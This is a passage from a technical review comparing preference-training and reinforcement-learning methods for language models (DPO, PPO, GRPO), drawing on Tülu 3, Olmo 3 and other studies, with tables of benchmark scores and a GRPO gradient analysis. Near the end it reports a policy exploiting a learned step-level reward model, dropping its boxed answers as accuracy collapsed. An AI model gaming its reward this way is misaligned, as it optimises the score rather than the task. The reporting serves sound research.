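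A gain of about a point is as large as PPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback, so the prompts don't always rank last. Ivison and colleagues chose their extra prompts by subject, while Shen and colleagues chose theirs by whether the reward model was likely to score the responses wrongly. A prompt's value therefore depends partly on the reward model that scores its responses.

### Tülu 3: tuning matters as much as the choice of loss

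*Tulu 3* (2024) comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also produced the original study. It describes an early test in which the developers varied the training method but used UltraFeedback as the preference data throughout.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8–52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5–55.5 |
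| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8–57.3 |

Training on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO had raised Tülu 2's score by 4.2 points, but here it slightly lowered the score of a stronger SFT model. Only length-normalized DPO, which divides each log ratio by the length of the response, improved on that model. It was also tried the most times. Its scores span 10.5 points, and cutting training from three passes to one, with nothing else changed, raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3. This 3.9-point increase is more than three times the gap between PPO and DPO in the original study.

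The developers later compared PPO with DPO on a newer preference dataset, training the reward model on the same pairs and giving PPO the same prompts. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO at every setting they tried, and took 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one. This reverses the original ranking, but the comparison favored DPO because the developers had been choosing their data and settings by how well DPO performed, and had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it. They acknowledge that more work might have put PPO ahead.

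Changing the data gave larger and more reliable gains. The developers' best mixture of preference data added 1.8 points over UltraFeedback at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 at 70 billion. They suggest that the larger model gained more because weaker models had written most of UltraFeedback's responses. Using more distinct prompts helped, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by re-pairing the same responses did not. The choice of judge hardly mattered, with labels from five models, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, leading to averages between 56.6 and 57.3.

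Even the comparison between datasets depends on tuning, however. At 70 billion parameters, the developers tried two mixtures at more than one learning rate:

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.2 | 74.4 |

The earlier mixture scores 1.6 points above the final one at the higher learning rate but 3.2 points below it at the lower rate. Controlled comparisons usually require fixing the learning rate in advance, and someone who did so could have picked the wrong data.

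The developers kept length-normalized DPO for the preference pairs and used PPO for a separate last stage, which they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this stage, programs check whether the model answered maths problems correctly and followed precise instructions.

### Olmo 3: better data for DPO, then reinforcement learning

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the clearest later support for ranking preference data first. It compares several preference datasets for a 7B chat model, using DPO with each.

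| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New responses from stronger models, with a stronger judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model's responses chosen over a small model's | 57.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 |

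Changing the data while keeping the same loss changed the score by 5.0 points. A better judge and better responses did not raise the score by themselves. It rose only when the developers made the rejected responses worse, as delta learning would predict. About 70% of the final gain comes from BIG-Bench Hard alone, so the gain is less broad than it looks.

Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, kept improving beyond that. The developers therefore treated the size of the dataset as a setting to tune.

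DPO and reinforcement learning also each improved the 7B reasoning model, and using both improved it most. The SFT model averaged 70.1. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. The separate gains of 2.6 and 1.8 add up to 4.4, close to the combined gain of 4.0, so the model seems to learn mostly different things from the two stages. DPO helped more with coding and AIME 2024, while reinforcement learning helped more with following precise instructions. These are single runs, and the two stages used different prompts and reward sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

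The 32B chat model went through both stages in turn, and the larger contribution depends on the task:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Whether DPO's preference pairs or reinforcement learning contributed more depends on the task. On AIME 2025, a competition maths benchmark, DPO added 15 points and reinforcement learning added another 35. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests chat, DPO produced the whole gain and reinforcement learning reversed more than a third of it.

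The training stages also affect each other, so a model's score after DPO may not predict how well it does after reinforcement learning. When the developers limited how much longer the chosen responses could be than the rejected ones, the DPO model did worse on maths but wrote shorter answers. After reinforcement learning, it did better than the model that had scored higher after DPO. The developers suspect that, for the 7B model, concise answers made better use of the limited length that reinforcement learning allowed.

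They kept both stages. An account from the development team in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* suggests that DPO helps the model settle on more stable reasoning strategies before reinforcement learning begins. Recipes have since changed again. According to Interconnects, developers in 2026 often train several specialist models, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merge them into one.

### What changes when a program checks the answer

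In maths and coding, a program can often replace the learned reward model by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code. This makes gains easier to attribute. If DPO and a policy gradient method both learn from the program's results, any difference between them must come from the source of the responses or how the optimizer used them, rather than from errors in an explicit reward model.

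Two results suggest that the learned reward model's mistakes matter. In Shen and colleagues' runs, scores improved throughout training on tasks graded by a program, but began to fall after about 2,100 steps on tasks graded by an ordinary learned reward model. *Tulu 3* reports that adding a reward model's scores to the program's gave worse GSM8K results than using the program's scores alone.

A program that checks answers can still pass a right answer with faulty reasoning, and it doesn't measure any other skill. When the Tülu 3 developers weakened the KL penalty, the average score across all benchmarks usually fell, even though the reward for maths was exact. In the final 8B model, the RLVR stage raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6 but lowered safety from 87.2 to 85.5, and the overall average rose by just 0.4. In the 70B model, the average rose by 0.1.

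The ranking itself also needs translating. There are no preference labels left to improve, so "data" now means the prompts and their known answers, and the choice of prompts matters for a reason that the mathematics of GRPO makes plain. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct answer gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the average update for that problem is

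$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{wrong}\big]\Big)$$

If $p = 0.1$, a correct answer gets a weight of 3, a wrong one gets −1/3, and the factor in front is 0.3. If the policy always succeeds or always fails, the factor is zero and the policy learns nothing. Olmo 3's version of GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so the factor becomes $p(1-p)$, the variance of the reward. Checking answers with a program therefore removes most of the reward's error, but the reward can still have low variance. For the 7B reasoning model, the Olmo 3 developers discarded problems that the starting model solved in more than 62.5% of attempts.

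The bracket has the same form as the DPO gradient. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a version of this, showing that GRPO with verifiable rewards amounts to a contrastive loss whose weights depend on the policy's success rate. If online DPO uses a random correct answer as chosen and a random wrong one as rejected, it differs from GRPO mainly in how it weights each problem.

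In the maths experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, fresh responses mattered far more than the choice between online DPO and GRPO. A program supplied the labels in every run, so reward error can't explain the benefit of fresh responses.

### The optimizer can still decide the result

In *Humanline* (2025), the drop in performance from training on stale responses depended on the optimizer, so neither sampling nor the optimizer has a fixed share of it. The paper trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on maths using GRPO, with rewards for correctness and format. Sampling 64 times as many responses once every 64 steps gave significantly worse results than sampling fresh responses at each step. A different clipping rule closed the gap within 1,000 steps, and both versions eventually solved about 59% of the MATH500 test problems.

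Among GRPO variants that work, the differences are usually small. *Logics-STEM* (2026) compares GRPO with DAPO, a modified version of it, starting from the same 8B model. DAPO averages 0.9 points higher over six benchmarks, but its entire lead comes from two maths competitions, and GRPO scores slightly higher on a third.

Li's estimate that the loss function is worth about 1 point comes from offline methods. It would be unsafe to apply it to online ones, where a variant that doesn't work can lower scores by much more. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li ran GRPO with three forms of its loss, which scored 58.0, 39.6 and 5.2 on GSM8K. Li calls the last a pathological failure, and it may be due more to the settings than to the method.

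The rankings also changed with model size in Li's runs. Online training beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but trailed it by 1.5 points at 0.5 billion. Li didn't run online training at 3 or 7 billion. Among the offline methods, SimPO went from last at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7) to first at 7 billion (85.8), while SFT went from first (54.4) to last (76.4). The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, but using LoRA made little difference at 3 billion.

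Answer format may explain much of that reversal. The main scores count a correct answer as wrong if the model doesn't present it in a form the checking program can extract. Under more lenient marking, the 7B SFT model gains 3.9 points and the SimPO model loses 4.9, which shrinks SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reverses the usual switch from a learned reward model to a program that checks answers. The learned model scored each step of a maths solution and stayed fixed while GRPO trained the policy against it. The policy stopped putting its final answers in the marked box, and accuracy fell by 36.5 points to 4.3%. Adding the program's result to the learned scores didn't prevent the collapse. By comparison, when the program supplied the reward, doubling the learning rate lowered accuracy by 3.4 points.

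In this experiment the reward mattered far more than the optimizer's settings, although the original ranking placed it low. But Ivison and colleagues compared reward models that all worked, whereas this one failed as a training target. Its scores still worked when the researchers used them only as a baseline for judging whether an outcome was better than expected, and accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points of ordinary GRPO.
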